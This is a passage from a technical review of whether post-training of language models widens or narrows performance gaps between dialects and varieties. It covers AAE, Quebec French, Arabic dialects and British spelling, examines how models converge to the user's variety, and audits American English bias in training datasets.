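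### Rarer text or worse service

A higher loss could simply mean that AAE is rarer in the training data. But rarity by itself should cost very little. Imagine a perfect predictor of both varieties that has to work out from the text which one it is reading. If AAE makes up a share *w* of all texts, then

$$-\log P(x)\le -\log P_{\text{AAE}}(x)+\log\frac{1}{w}$$

The last term is the most loss that can be added by not giving the predictor the variety in advance, and it applies once per text. If one text in a hundred is in AAE, the term is 4.6 nats, or about 0.05 nats per token over a 100-token problem. Even if one text in a million is in AAE, it is 0.14 nats per token, well below the 0.56 that Yang measured. So either the models have learned AAE less well, or the AAE texts are harder for any predictor. The second is quite possible, since AAE speakers can often choose between leaving out "is"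 and keeping it, and informal spelling varies.

Some evidence connects higher loss on a dialect with worse service to its speakers. Pan and colleagues rewrote questions in six dialects, and Singaporean English produced both the largest rise in perplexity and the largest losses of accuracy overall. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) found that models had higher perplexity when filling in missing phrases in AAE, and that they sometimes misunderstood it. One model did not understand that "he faded" meant "he's high", so a user who wrote that would get a bad answer even if the model was good at maths.

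But loss poorly predicts how much a model's accuracy will drop. In Yang's experiments on chat models, AAE lowered accuracy on the reasoning problems by 3.09 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yet deleting 15% of the characters raised perplexity more than AAE did. Khmer translations had a lower perplexity per token than the English originals, but this does not mean the models serve Khmer speakers better than English speakers.

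The loss results also concern AAE, while the gap that opened in Mistral was between US and Indian English. Yang found that Indian English generated with Multi-VALUE had about four times the perplexity of the standard text, but Multi-VALUE is designed to overuse uncommon features, so the perplexity of real Indian English is probably lower. A more direct test would use matched requests in the varieties the team cares about. The team would record the extra loss on each dialect version under the base model, then check whether the chat model fails mostly on the requests where that extra loss was high. If it does, the weakness probably began in base training. Otherwise, the loss gap does little to explain the chat model's failures, and the fine-tuning data becomes a more promising place to look.

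## Repeating the comparison on other tasks and kinds of text

The gap that opened in the Mistral models was measured on a single guessing game. If post-training tends to widen gaps between varieties, it should also do so on maths problems, on exam questions and in languages other than English. There is little evidence on this, because most studies of dialect leave out the base model and so can't show at which stage of training a gap arose.

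### Gaps in finished chat models

One of the better tests is ReDial, which Lin and colleagues released in 2025. It covers maths, logic, programming and planning, and it supplied the paired reasoning problems that Yang used to measure prediction loss. For the 2026 repetition, Yang rebuilt the test, corrected a number of mistakes, and ran it on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 mini and recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In one programming question, for example, a replacement meant for function names had turned the word "sequence" into "python_function". Models in every family and at every size scored lower on the AAE versions, so the gap has persisted as models have improved.

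The 3.09-point loss on AAE described earlier comes from a separate experiment with nine smaller chat models. Noise and translation did less harm, which is odd because when Yang compared the models' internal states after they read each version, the states for AAE were the closest to those for the standard text. The models apparently represented the AAE and standard versions as very similar but still solved fewer of the AAE ones.

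Pan and colleagues found that three grammar rules explained most of the lost accuracy in several dialects: "it" in place of "there" ("it's a problem with the car"), leaving out "is" or "are" ("she at work"), and "y'all". They did not compare base models with the chat versions trained from them, but their result would make that comparison easy. A team could write a few hundred pairs of questions that differ in only one of these features and run them on both versions. If the loss from "it's a problem with the car" were the same before and after post-training, there would be little point in searching the fine-tuning data for its cause.

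### Quebec idioms

The closest thing to a second before-and-after test of two varieties is a study of French idioms, *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025). Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues collected 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from the standard French of France. In Quebec, for example, "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" (literally "fasten your toque with wire") means "brace yourself". Models had to choose the right definition of each expression from a list of ten. The researchers tested 111 models, including 21 for which they had both a base and an instruction-tuned version.

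Tuning raised the score on Quebec idioms by only 2.3% on average, and Beauchemin and colleagues conclude that it has no real benefit for this task. That average leaves out the French idioms, so it can't tell us what happened to the gap. But they publish both scores for every model, and the gaps follow by subtraction. Here are five of the models, with the percentage correct:

| Model | Base, Quebec | Base, France | Tuned, Quebec | Tuned, France | Gap in points |
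|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 1.4 to 11.6 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 32.9 | 0.6 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.8 | 49.0 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 14.2 to 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.5 | 72.2 | 39.0 | 50.7 | 23.7 to 11.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57.4 | 84.7 | 33.5 | 54.0 | 27.3 to 20.5 |

The Llama and Granite base models both scored about 10% on both sets, which is what random guessing gets on this test. Because of this floor effect, the dramatic apparent amplification in their rows is hard to interpret. We can't tell, for example, whether Granite's base model was already better at French idioms than Quebec ones.

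The three Qwen models are the only ones in the results whose base versions were well above chance on both sets, and in all three the gap shrank. But Qwen2.5 32B got worse on both sets, and its gap shrank because it lost more on French idioms (21.5 points) than on Quebec ones (9.5 points). Qwen3 14B's gap shrank in points but grew slightly as a ratio, from 1.5 to 1.6.

The answer format is a more likely explanation for Qwen2.5 32B's result than tuning having made it forget a thousand French idioms. Models had to reply with only the number of the right definition, counting from zero, so the third definition was "2". A chat model that counted from one, or started by explaining the idiom, could be marked wrong even if it had picked the right definition. Some of the other scores also suggest a format problem. The base version of Gemma 2 9B got 2.2% on Quebec idioms and 0.4% on French ones, far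 worse than guessing. Aya Expanse 8B apparently appears twice in the results under slightly different names, scoring 0% on the French idioms in one entry and 67.3% in the other.

Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that models fall below chance on Quebec idioms because their training in standard French misleads them. That wouldn't explain why some of the same models also fall below chance on idioms from France. Until somebody reruns the test and counts how often each model gives a valid answer, these results are weak evidence about post-training in either direction.

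The two sets also contain different expressions from different dictionaries, and the Quebec ones may be more obscure. Beauchemin and colleagues plan to check this by collecting scores from human readers, but they don't have any yet.

### Quebec grammar

A test that doesn't require the model to write an answer avoids the format problem. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,761 pairs of Quebec French sentences, each with one correct sentence and one that contains a small error. A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The material comes from the Office québécois de la langue française, the government body that decides what counts as good French in Quebec, so the test covers Quebec's standard variety. It can show whether post-training damages a model's knowledge of that variety, but with no second group to compare, it can't show whether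 a gap widened.

The paper's main example of damage is Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary negation. In the paper's text, the model's score falls from 96.49% to 85.09% after instruction tuning, but in the results tables it falls from 94.74% to 89.47%. With 114 negation pairs, that is a drop of 13 pairs according to the text and 6 according to the tables. In the tables, the model's net loss over all 1,761 pairs was only 14, less than one percentage point, and it improved on 8 of the 20 kinds of grammar.

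The negation result may still be real, because it recurs in other models. In the tables, all seven Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models did worse on negation after tuning, by between 1 and 10 pairs. The seven Qwen2.5 models showed no such pattern. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that training for conversation may overwrite some grammar, or that the drop may come from tuning in English and testing in French. A third possibility is that tuning on conversations makes a model assign slightly lower probability to any sentence presented on its own.

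### Typing errors

Text with typing errors also differs from textbook writing, and base and tuned models have been properly compared on it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates typing errors by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adding or dropping a letter, or swapping two letters typed by different hands. They applied it to five kinds of task in up to 12 languages and tested nine base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, along with the tuned version of each.

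On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, the tuned Gemma models' score fell from about 48 to 33 when 40 typing errors were added per 100 words. In many of the comparisons, the tuned models lost at least as many points as their base models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves scores on clean text without making models more robust.

That summary is reasonable, but it doesn't show that tuning made the models more fragile. The tuned models started from higher scores, so they would lose more points even if the proportional loss stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues plot the base models' scores without listing them, so it is hard to check whether the proportional loss changed. Users who type badly get a better model than before, though in some cases bad typing lowers its scores by more points than it used to.

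Adding more solved examples to the prompt didn't close the gap between clean and mistyped text either. Gemma and Qwen each improved by nearly the same amount on both kinds of text.

The type of error also affects the score. With 40% corruption, the tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 42.7 on the maths problems when the errors were realistic keyboard slips, and 26.0 when they ignored the layout of the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues think models have probably seen plenty of ordinary typing mistakes in their training data. If so, the model copes better with realistic slips because they are familiar, which fits the idea that it handles common varieties better than rare ones.

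These results also make Yang's comparison between AAE and noise harder to interpret. In Yang's harshest condition, a program deleted 15% of characters, enough to damage more than half of five-letter words, but accuracy fell by no more than 1.23 points. Gemma's 15-point drop came from lighter damage. One difference is that Yang's problems were multiple-choice and in English, while Zhao and colleagues averaged over several languages and gave the models no answers to choose from. English was among the languages least affected by typing errors. AAE lowered accuracy more than noise did on Yang's version of ReDial, but I wouldn't expect the same ranking on every test.

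### Unusual tokenization

Fine-tuning can also shrink a gap. The clearest case involves text that looks normal to a reader but is split into unusual tokens. A tokenizer usually turns "cat" into one token, but the same word can also reach the model as "c", "a" and "t". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on text split in ways that were absent from their training. Chat models still performed surprisingly well. With everything split into single characters, Qwen2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance over 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%.

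Base models did very badly when they had to write an answer to such text. When a user who liked having guests asked for a recipe, one model began "I aam glade tio hear", and the rest of its reply was worse. Zheng and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 and found that most of the improvement came with SFT. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning added little.

To find out why, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B several times, changing one thing each time. They measured the share of words in its answers that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words:

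| Fine-tuning | Result with character-by-character prompts |
|---|---|
| Normal SFT | 79% common words |
| Training on the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's | Still coherent |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels instead of chat markers | Still coherent |
| No labels between prompt and answer | 7% common words |
| Chat markers kept, but each "prompt" is just the start of an answer | 18% common words |

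The model therefore needed real requests with answers, and a clear boundary between each request and its answer. When either was missing, it still only continued the text it was given.

Two smaller tests support this explanation. When asked to repeat a word that had been split into pieces, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chat version 92.0%, so both could read such words. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair, where one was misspelled and the other was correct but split into pieces, both versions performed at about chance. Both versions seem to be able to read the text but treat it as full of mistakes. The base model then imitates the mistakes, while the chat model has learned to answer in its own tidy style.

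People don't write to chatbots in single-character tokens, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test dialects, which change words and grammar too. But the same thing could affect a dialect experiment. A base model might understand a request full of nonstandard spellings and reply in a similar style, and a grader that looks for an exact answer would mark it wrong. Fine-tuning would then seem to improve the model's understanding when it had only changed the style of its replies.

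### Stereotype scores

The largest study of changes during training, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), measured preference for stereotypes rather than performance gaps. It tested more than 780 checkpoints from several model families on pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

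In OLMo 2 1B, the scores rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pre-training, around when the model learned to predict ordinary text. After that, the overall score hardly changed, including during SFT, DPO and RLVR. Scores for some kinds of stereotype shifted a little, not always in the same direction. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training increased the strength of the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 1B and reduced it by 8.9% in Llama 3.2 1B. They conclude that developers need to tackle bias in pre-training instead of relying on post-training to remove it.

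Both sentences in a pair are in standard English and differ in what they say about a group. The test contains no requests from members of that group or answers to such requests, so it can't measure how well the model serves them. Its results therefore aren't evidence that service gaps also form early and then stay the same.

Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that the model has to answer. Early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the 1B and 7B models strongly favored particular answer letters, even after post-training. Since the stereotyped answers were spread evenly over the letters, a model that always picked "A" would appear to have almost no bias.

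### Second-language writers and people with less schooling

None of the experiments in this section recruited people writing in a second language or people with little schooling. The study by Ryan and colleagues comes closest to covering the first group, since its Indian and Nigerian players were native speakers of Telugu and Yoruba. But they were speaking established national varieties of English, rather than English as beginners.

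Typing errors are a poor substitute for the mistakes of language learners or people who spell by ear. A keyboard slip can affect almost any word, while a learner whose first language has no articles may repeatedly leave out "the". Someone who spells by ear will also make the same mistake each time, which may produce a different real word. A team that serves such users would do better to collect a few hundred of their requests, write a standard version of each, and test the base and chat models on both versions.

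The table below sets the studies side by side. "Unknown" means that the study can't show what post-training did to the gap.

| Study | Groups or texts compared | Base and tuned versions compared? | Change in the gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | US, Indian and Nigerian English | Yes | Wider in the Mistral models, mixed in others |
| Yang, accuracy on ReDial | Standard English and AAE | No | Unknown |
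| Pan and colleagues | Standard English and rewritten dialect versions | No | Unknown |
| Beauchemin and colleagues, idioms | French of Quebec and of France | Yes | Wider where the base model was guessing, narrower where it scored well; answer format may distort both |
| Beauchemin and colleagues, grammar | Standard Quebec French only | Yes | No gap to measure; some models lost accuracy on negation |
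| Zhao and colleagues | Clean and mistyped text | Yes | Often the same or wider in points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Normal and unusual token splits | Yes | Narrower, mostly after SFT |
| Yahia and colleagues | Stereotyped and opposite sentences | Yes | Little overall change, but not a measure of service |

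## Testing whether the model replies in the user's variety

A model can interpret a request in AAE correctly and still reply in standard English. To find out whether post-training changed the variety of the replies, a team therefore has to measure that variety separately from accuracy.

The issue is especially pressing in Arabic, where the standard variety is very different from what people speak at home. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) explain in *AL-QASIDA* that Modern Standard Arabic has no native speakers. People grow up with a dialect and learn the standard later, and many with little schooling never learn it well. The standard, Egyptian and Jordanian versions of the sentence "I want to tell you something very good" have no word in common.

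One of the researchers chatted with GPT-4o in Egyptian Arabic and asked it to stop using standard Arabic. Its reply began with an agreement in Egyptian Arabic, then switched back to standard Arabic. It took 14 turns to get a reply that was Egyptian enough.

### A score for Arabic replies

Robinson and colleagues score each reply with two existing classifiers. One estimates how dialectal the text is, from 0 for pure standard Arabic to 1 for pure dialect, without regard to which dialect. The other estimates the probability that the text comes from a particular country, without regard to how dialectal it is. The score, called ADI2, multiplies the two:

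$$\text{ADI2}(y)=P(y\text{ is dialectal})\times P(y\text{ is from country }C)$$

If an Egyptian user gets a reply with a dialectness of 0.8 and a 0.6 probability of being Egyptian, the reply scores 0.48, the product of the two. A reply in standard Arabic that happens to look Egyptian might have a dialectness of 0.05 and a probability of 0.9, which gives only 0.045. Before scoring, the researchers delete anything the model copied from the prompt, since base models often repeat it.

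Even a perfect reply can score well below 1, because neighbouring dialects overlap. If a sentence is equally natural in Syria, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, the country classifier may give each a probability of about a third, so a fully dialectal reply to a Syrian user would score about 0.33. Robinson and colleagues therefore also report a version of the score that adds up the probabilities for all the countries in a region.

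Researchers tested nine models on the Arabic dialects of eight countries, from Morocco to Kuwait. They made the prompts by putting tweets, song lyrics, encyclopedia sentences and everyday travel phrases into templates such as "Write a story beginning with this line". Native speakers translated the templates into each dialect.

Three of the models came in both a base and a tuned version. The base versions of Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+ kept to the user's dialect better than the tuned ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed no such drop, and both its versions were among the best of the nine. Post-training can evidently push a model towards standard Arabic, but it doesn't have to. Almost all the scores were below 0.5, and the low ones mostly came from replies in standard Arabic rather than in the wrong dialect.

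The Command result needs a caveat, because a base model that simply continues a dialect tweet in the same dialect gets a good ADI2 score without answering the user. Two speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic rated samples of 50 replies and found that the base version of Command-R+ was better than the post-trained version at using the right dialect but bad at doing what the user had asked. It would be fairer to compare the two versions only on replies that fulfil the request.

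### Inability or habit

Robinson and colleagues think that poor knowledge of the dialects is mostly not the reason for the low scores. In their tests, the tuned models scored higher translating from dialect into English than from English into dialect. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the scores count overlap with a reference translation, and overlap in English is not on the same scale as overlap in a dialect with no agreed spelling. The human ratings are better evidence. Raters found that the tuned models' replies were fluent and did what the user had asked, but were mostly not in the right dialect. The more dialectal replies were also not noticeably less fluent.

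The models still had limited ability to write dialect. When the researchers asked in English for a reply in a particular dialect, GPT-4o was the only model to score above 0.13, and it did so for just half of the dialects. In many tests of translation between standard Arabic and a dialect, leaving the sentence unchanged would have scored at least as well as the model's translation. The evidence therefore suggests that the models strongly tend to write standard Arabic, and that their ability to write dialect is limited and varies a lot between dialects.

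### The convergence ratio

For English, Kou and colleagues count particular features instead of using a classifier. They wrote 287 requests and used rules to produce versions in six varieties, along with informal and formal standard English. Their measure starts with density, the share of places in a text where the writer could have used a feature of variety *v* and did:

$$D_v(x)=\frac{\text{features used}}{\text{features used}+\text{opportunities not taken}}$$

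The convergence ratio then compares the model's replies to the two versions of each request:

$$CR_v=\frac{D_v(\text{replies to }v)-D_v(\text{replies to standard})}{D_v(\text{requests in }v)-D_v(\text{standard requests})}$$

Each term is an average over all the requests. Suppose the AAE requests use an AAE feature in 40% of the possible places and the standard requests in none. If the model uses one in 5% of the possible places in its replies to the AAE requests and in 1% in its replies to the standard ones, the ratio is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0), or 0.10, so the replies differ a tenth as much as the requests did. A ratio of 0 means that the user's variety made no difference to the replies.

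To avoid counting copied words, the program ignores any run of four words that also appears in the request, and anything in quotation marks. If the user writes "Do y'all have any tips", a reply that repeats the question gets no credit for "y'all", but one that suggests "y'all could try a matinee" gets credit. For spelling, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) and Nigerian Pidgin, many replies contain too few places where a feature could appear, so the researchers use features per 100 words instead of density.

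The AAE score is based on only five features: "ain't", "y'all", "done" for completed actions, "finna" or "gon" for the future, and multiple negation. Kou and colleagues left out two of the best-known features, the missing *-s* in "who keep dragging me" and the missing "is" in "she at work". For at least one model, their detectors wrongly reported each of these in more than half of the replies to standard requests. A score near zero therefore means that the model's replies contain few or none of these five features, though they may contain other features of AAE.

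### Ten model families, stage by stage

Kou and colleagues applied the measure to ten families of open models with a public checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Here are their convergence ratios for OLMo 2 7B. They prompted the base model in up to three ways: with the request alone, with the chat model's markers added, and with the request written as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant.

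| Feature of the request | Base, request alone | Base, chat markers | Base, conversation | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.136 | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Informal standard English | not reported | 0.413 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| AAE, written by rule | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| AAE, tweets by people | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
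| Singlish | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

British spelling is the clearest case. Its use fell at both stages, however the researchers prompted the base model, and then stayed about the same after reinforcement learning, at 0.060.

The fall for informal English is much larger, from 0.413 to 0.009, but most of it depends on the prompt. With the conversation layout, the base model started at only 0.023, and SFT raised the figure slightly. The base model probably scored higher without that layout because a base model that sees a request on its own, or surrounded by unfamiliar markers, often continues writing as the user. That text will probably stay informal because the user was already writing informally, which isn't the same as adapting to somebody else.

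The step from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem, because the researchers prompted both checkpoints the same way. Convergence to informal English fell at that step in all ten families, and convergence to British spelling fell in nine. Preference tuning clearly has an effect of its own here, whereas in the word-guessing games it changed little and SFT made most of the difference.

When the requests were written by rule, the base model's convergence to AAE was already very low, so SFT could reduce it only slightly. Kou and colleagues also used 225 tweets that people had written in AAE and others had translated into standard English. On these, the base model's convergence was 0.080 or 0.150 with the first two kinds of prompt, and it was below 0.01 after SFT. The rule-written requests may therefore understate how much dialect base models produce, although these tweets are not typical either,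 because every one contained at least one of the five features.

After DPO, OLMo 2 7B still adapted to requests in formal standard English, with a ratio of 0.141. Post-training mainly stopped the model from shifting its replies away from standard English to match users, rather than from adapting to them at all.

### Levelling down

DPO narrowed the difference in convergence between prestigious and stigmatized varieties, although Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite before running the main experiment. They calculated the difference by averaging convergence to British spelling and to informal and formal standard English, then subtracting the average for stigmatized varieties such as AAE and Singlish. For OLMo 2 7B, it fell from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO. In all ten model families, it was smaller after DPO than at the first available checkpoint.

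The gap narrowed because the leading group lost ground. Users of British spelling got fewer replies in their own spelling than before, while AAE speakers went from very little AAE to almost none. (The replies are also only part of the picture, since the DPO training itself favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish.)

Convergence in the base model already roughly followed the varieties' social prestige. The rank correlation between the two was 0.778 for the base version of OLMo 2 7B and 0.845 after DPO. Kou and colleagues ranked British English highest in prestige, Australian English second and the other four varieties tied at the bottom. With that many ties, 0.845 is the highest possible correlation, and it falls to 0.778 if Australian English comes out just ahead of British. Both figures therefore show only that the two varieties measured mainly by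 spelling showed more convergence than the four measured by grammar and vocabulary. A model may reproduce "colour" more readily than "ain't" because of prestige, but also because British spelling is common in edited text and fits into any reply. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

The models could still write African American English (AAE) after post-training. When a system prompt said that the user writes in AAE and told the model to reply in the same variety, OLMo 2 7B after DPO used AAE features at 0.567 of the rate in real AAE text, compared with 0.009 by default. Tülu 3 8B reached 0.588 and OLMo 3 7B reached 0.411. The figures for Singlish were lower, between 0.251 and 0.391. These figures don't show whether a speaker would find the features natural.

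Tests of commercial chatbots show that a model doesn't have to reply to everyone in the same standard variety. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent 100 of their requests to five chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None had a ratio above 0.009 for AAE, but the ratios ranged from 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and from 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin, with Kimi K2.5 highest for Pidgin. They tested only the finished chatbots, so the results can't show which training stage preserved or taught this behaviour.

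### Conversation style and grammar

Other researchers have compared base and tuned models on features unrelated to dialect. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took conversations from films, radio interviews and a collection written for English learners. They had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part, usually from the sixth turn, and compared each reply with what the original speaker had said at that point.

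The base models generally adapted more to the previous speaker than the tuned models did, in the length of their replies and in their use of common words such as articles and pronouns. They often adapted more than the human speakers had. The tuned models were often closer to the human level, so a model that adapts less after post-training can be more like a person. The exception was proper names, which the tuned models repeated more often than people did.

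Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the replies to the learners' conversations and at first seemed to find the opposite. The analysis broke each sentence into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of "the" and a noun, and checked which rules from the previous turn recurred in the reply. In all eight model pairs, the tuned version reused more of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the share rose from 16.3% to 21.7%.

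But the tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure overall, so they overlapped more with any sentence, including unrelated ones from other conversations. When Eberstadt compared replies that used the same number of distinct grammatical rules, the odds that a tuned model would reuse a given rule were about 40% lower than for its base model, which agrees with Blevins and colleagues. Kou and colleagues count missed opportunities and subtract the replies to standard requests because, without such corrections, a model that only wrote longer answers would seem to be adapting more.

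These general measures of style can't replace a count of dialect features. Kou and colleagues tried two of them on OLMo 2 7B, and the results differed by less than 0.04 between varieties and between stages. A team that relied on them would probably miss the loss of British spelling.

### Registers other than the assistant's

Post-training also affects how well a model can write in different registers. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of a human-written text and compared the continuation with the author's own. The texts were in recent British English and ranged from news reports to romance novels. The comparison used six scales that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s from words and constructions that tend to occur together. One scale runs from "involved" writing, which resembles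 conversation, to "informational" writing, which resembles a report.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human authors. Its continuations differed from the originals by about as much as the second half of a human text differs from the first. Most of the models in the study were tuned, and most of them moved the texts towards informational writing. The tuned version of Llama failed completely on some texts and produced continuations with nearly the same style scores whatever the original's style.

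The researchers also compared two modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one for continuing text and one for chat. On the scales for involvement and narrative, the modes differed mainly in fiction and scored about the same in press and academic texts. As with OLMo, which retained formal English, the registers closest to an assistant's usual prose changed least. But both modes had been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't a true test of post-training.

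The prompts also differed. The tuned models needed an instruction to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words, while the base models received only the text. Adding a copy of ChatGPT's long system prompt shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's style considerably, with no change to the model. A team running such a test should therefore use the same system prompt for every tuned checkpoint, then repeat the test with other system prompts.

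The comparison was impossible in Czech because neither Llama nor OpenAI's older base model could produce usable text. The best Czech result, from Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from human writing as the worst results in English.

### Whether a model should reply in dialect

Nothing so far shows that a model should have a high convergence ratio. The case for replying in the user's variety is strongest where people can't comfortably read the standard variety. Robinson and colleagues argue that chatbots that work well only in standard Arabic mainly benefit people with more education, and that a formal reply to an informal dialect message sounds unnatural even to those who understand it. The first argument is much weaker for someone who writes in AAE but reads standard English every day.

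The argument against replying in the user's variety is that imitation can easily turn into caricature. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to rate replies to messages in their own variety. By default, GPT-3.5 kept 78% of the features of standard American English and 72% of those of standard British English, but 16% for Indian English and 3% for AAE. The British figure overstates how well the model kept distinctively British features, because nearly all the features it kept are also standard in American English. British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but in about 5% of the replies.

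Speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties rated these default replies as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than speakers of the two standard varieties did. They also rated GPT-3.5's understanding of the message 9% lower, but found its replies 10% more respectful. AAE speakers were an exception on stereotyping, rating the replies no worse than speakers of the standard varieties did.

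Telling the model to match the style of the message didn't solve the problem. With GPT-3.5, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%. Speakers found GPT-4's imitations warmer than GPT-3.5's and thought they showed better comprehension, but rated them another 18% higher for stereotyping. One Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me". A speaker of AAE was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot that reproduced it, and a Singaporean found one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

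Some of the differences in these ratings may come from the type of message or from the raters, because the messages were private letters for some varieties and Reddit posts, tweets or text messages for others, and different people rated each variety. Fleisig and colleagues also never tested GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so we can't tell how much of the stereotyping came from that instruction. Both models are now old, and newer ones may imitate better. But a better imitation won't satisfy someone who objects to a company's product using their community's dialect at all.

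The most defensible answer is to let users choose. Kou and colleagues cite a study by Sandoval and colleagues in which Black American participants preferred mainstream US English in formal settings and were more open to AAE in informal ones. Since the same person may want different varieties on different occasions, no single target for the convergence ratio could suit all AAE speakers, let alone speakers of every variety.

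The wording of an option affects whether the model acts on the user's choice. When Kou and colleagues told OLMo 2 7B to match the user's style without naming a variety, its convergence to British spelling rose from 0.058 to 0.104, but its convergence to AAE rose only from 0.001 to 0.003. A general "match my style" setting would therefore do much more for British users than for AAE speakers, who would have to name their variety to get a noticeable change. A team should test the model with no instruction, with a request for the named variety and with a request for the standard. Speakers of the variety should rate the replies for accuracy, stereotyping and condescension.

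## Looking for the cause in the demonstration data

In the Mistral models, nearly all of the widening happened during SFT, when the models' scores rose about twice as many points for US speakers as for Indian speakers. The demonstrations are therefore the obvious place to look for a cause. The usual explanation is that they cover few varieties of English, so the model learns to answer requests most reliably when the inputs and answers resemble those in the data.

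There are two hypotheses about the effect of demonstration data. The input hypothesis is that a group's accuracy improves more if its requests resemble the prompts in the demonstrations. The output hypothesis is that the model learns to write in the variety used in the demonstrated answers, whatever variety the user writes in. Suppose developers collected prompts from all over the world and had one language model answer them in standard American English. For a model trained on that dataset, the input hypothesis predicts a small accuracy gap, and the output hypothesis predicts that everyone will get replies in standard American English.

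An American majority in the data wouldn't prove either hypothesis. Training on American requests could help all users equally if everything the model learned from them carried over to other varieties.

### Auditing a dataset

The simplest audit counts words that differ between two varieties. For Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, the varieties were American and British English. They compiled 1,813 pairs of words, such as "color" and "colour" or "elevator" and "lift", and counted how often each form occurs in a dataset. The American share is

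$$P_{\text{US}}=\frac{f_{\text{US}}}{f_{\text{US}}+f_{\text{UK}}}$$

where *f* is the number of occurrences. In 21 public post-training datasets with 11.6 million samples, they found 28.9 million occurrences, and 76.17% of them were American. All 21 datasets leaned the same way, from 65.29% in Databricks Dolly to 89.72% in a set called WizardLM Evol-Instruct. The safety preference data, which comes from a single dataset, was 86.86% American.

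Three large collections (OpenOrca, Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN) supply about 60% of the occurrences and lower the overall figure. The other 18 datasets together are about 83% American. They include versions of UltraChat (84.23%), which was used to train Mistral SFT, and of the shared ChatGPT conversations (84.35%) used to train OpenChat. The two fine-tuned Mistral models therefore learned from similarly American data and ended up with similar gaps, but two models are far too few to establish a relationship.

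Nayeem and Rafiei also audited six collections of text for base training. These are the American shares, in per cent:

| Data | Spelling | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 72.9 | 61.4 |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| RedPajama (mixed, sample) | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Dolma (mixed, sample) | 77.3 | 67.8 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8 | 75.0 |
| Average of the 21 post-training datasets | 88.6 | 76.2 |

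The figures in this table are averages over word pairs, so a rare pair counts as much as a common one. That is why the spelling figure in the last row is so much higher than 76.17%. On this measure, web text contains about three American spellings for every British one, and the post-training data contains nearly eight.

SFT therefore adds to a lean towards American English that was already present in the base model's data, and the two datasets differ in narrowness only by degree. If that lean were enough to cause a gap, the base model should have one too. It may well have one, since the floor effect in the word game could have hidden it.

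Word counts can overstate or understate how much British English a dataset contains. "Lift" counts as British even when somebody lifts a weight, and Nayeem and Rafiei had to drop the pair "mail" and "post" from one dataset because "post" usually meant a post on a website. "Organize" counts as American, although some British publishers prefer it. A bigger problem is that British spelling is a poor stand-in for the varieties with the worst gaps. A dataset full of "colour" and "centre" could contain no Nigerian English, and the players in the word game were speaking, so there was no spelling to count.

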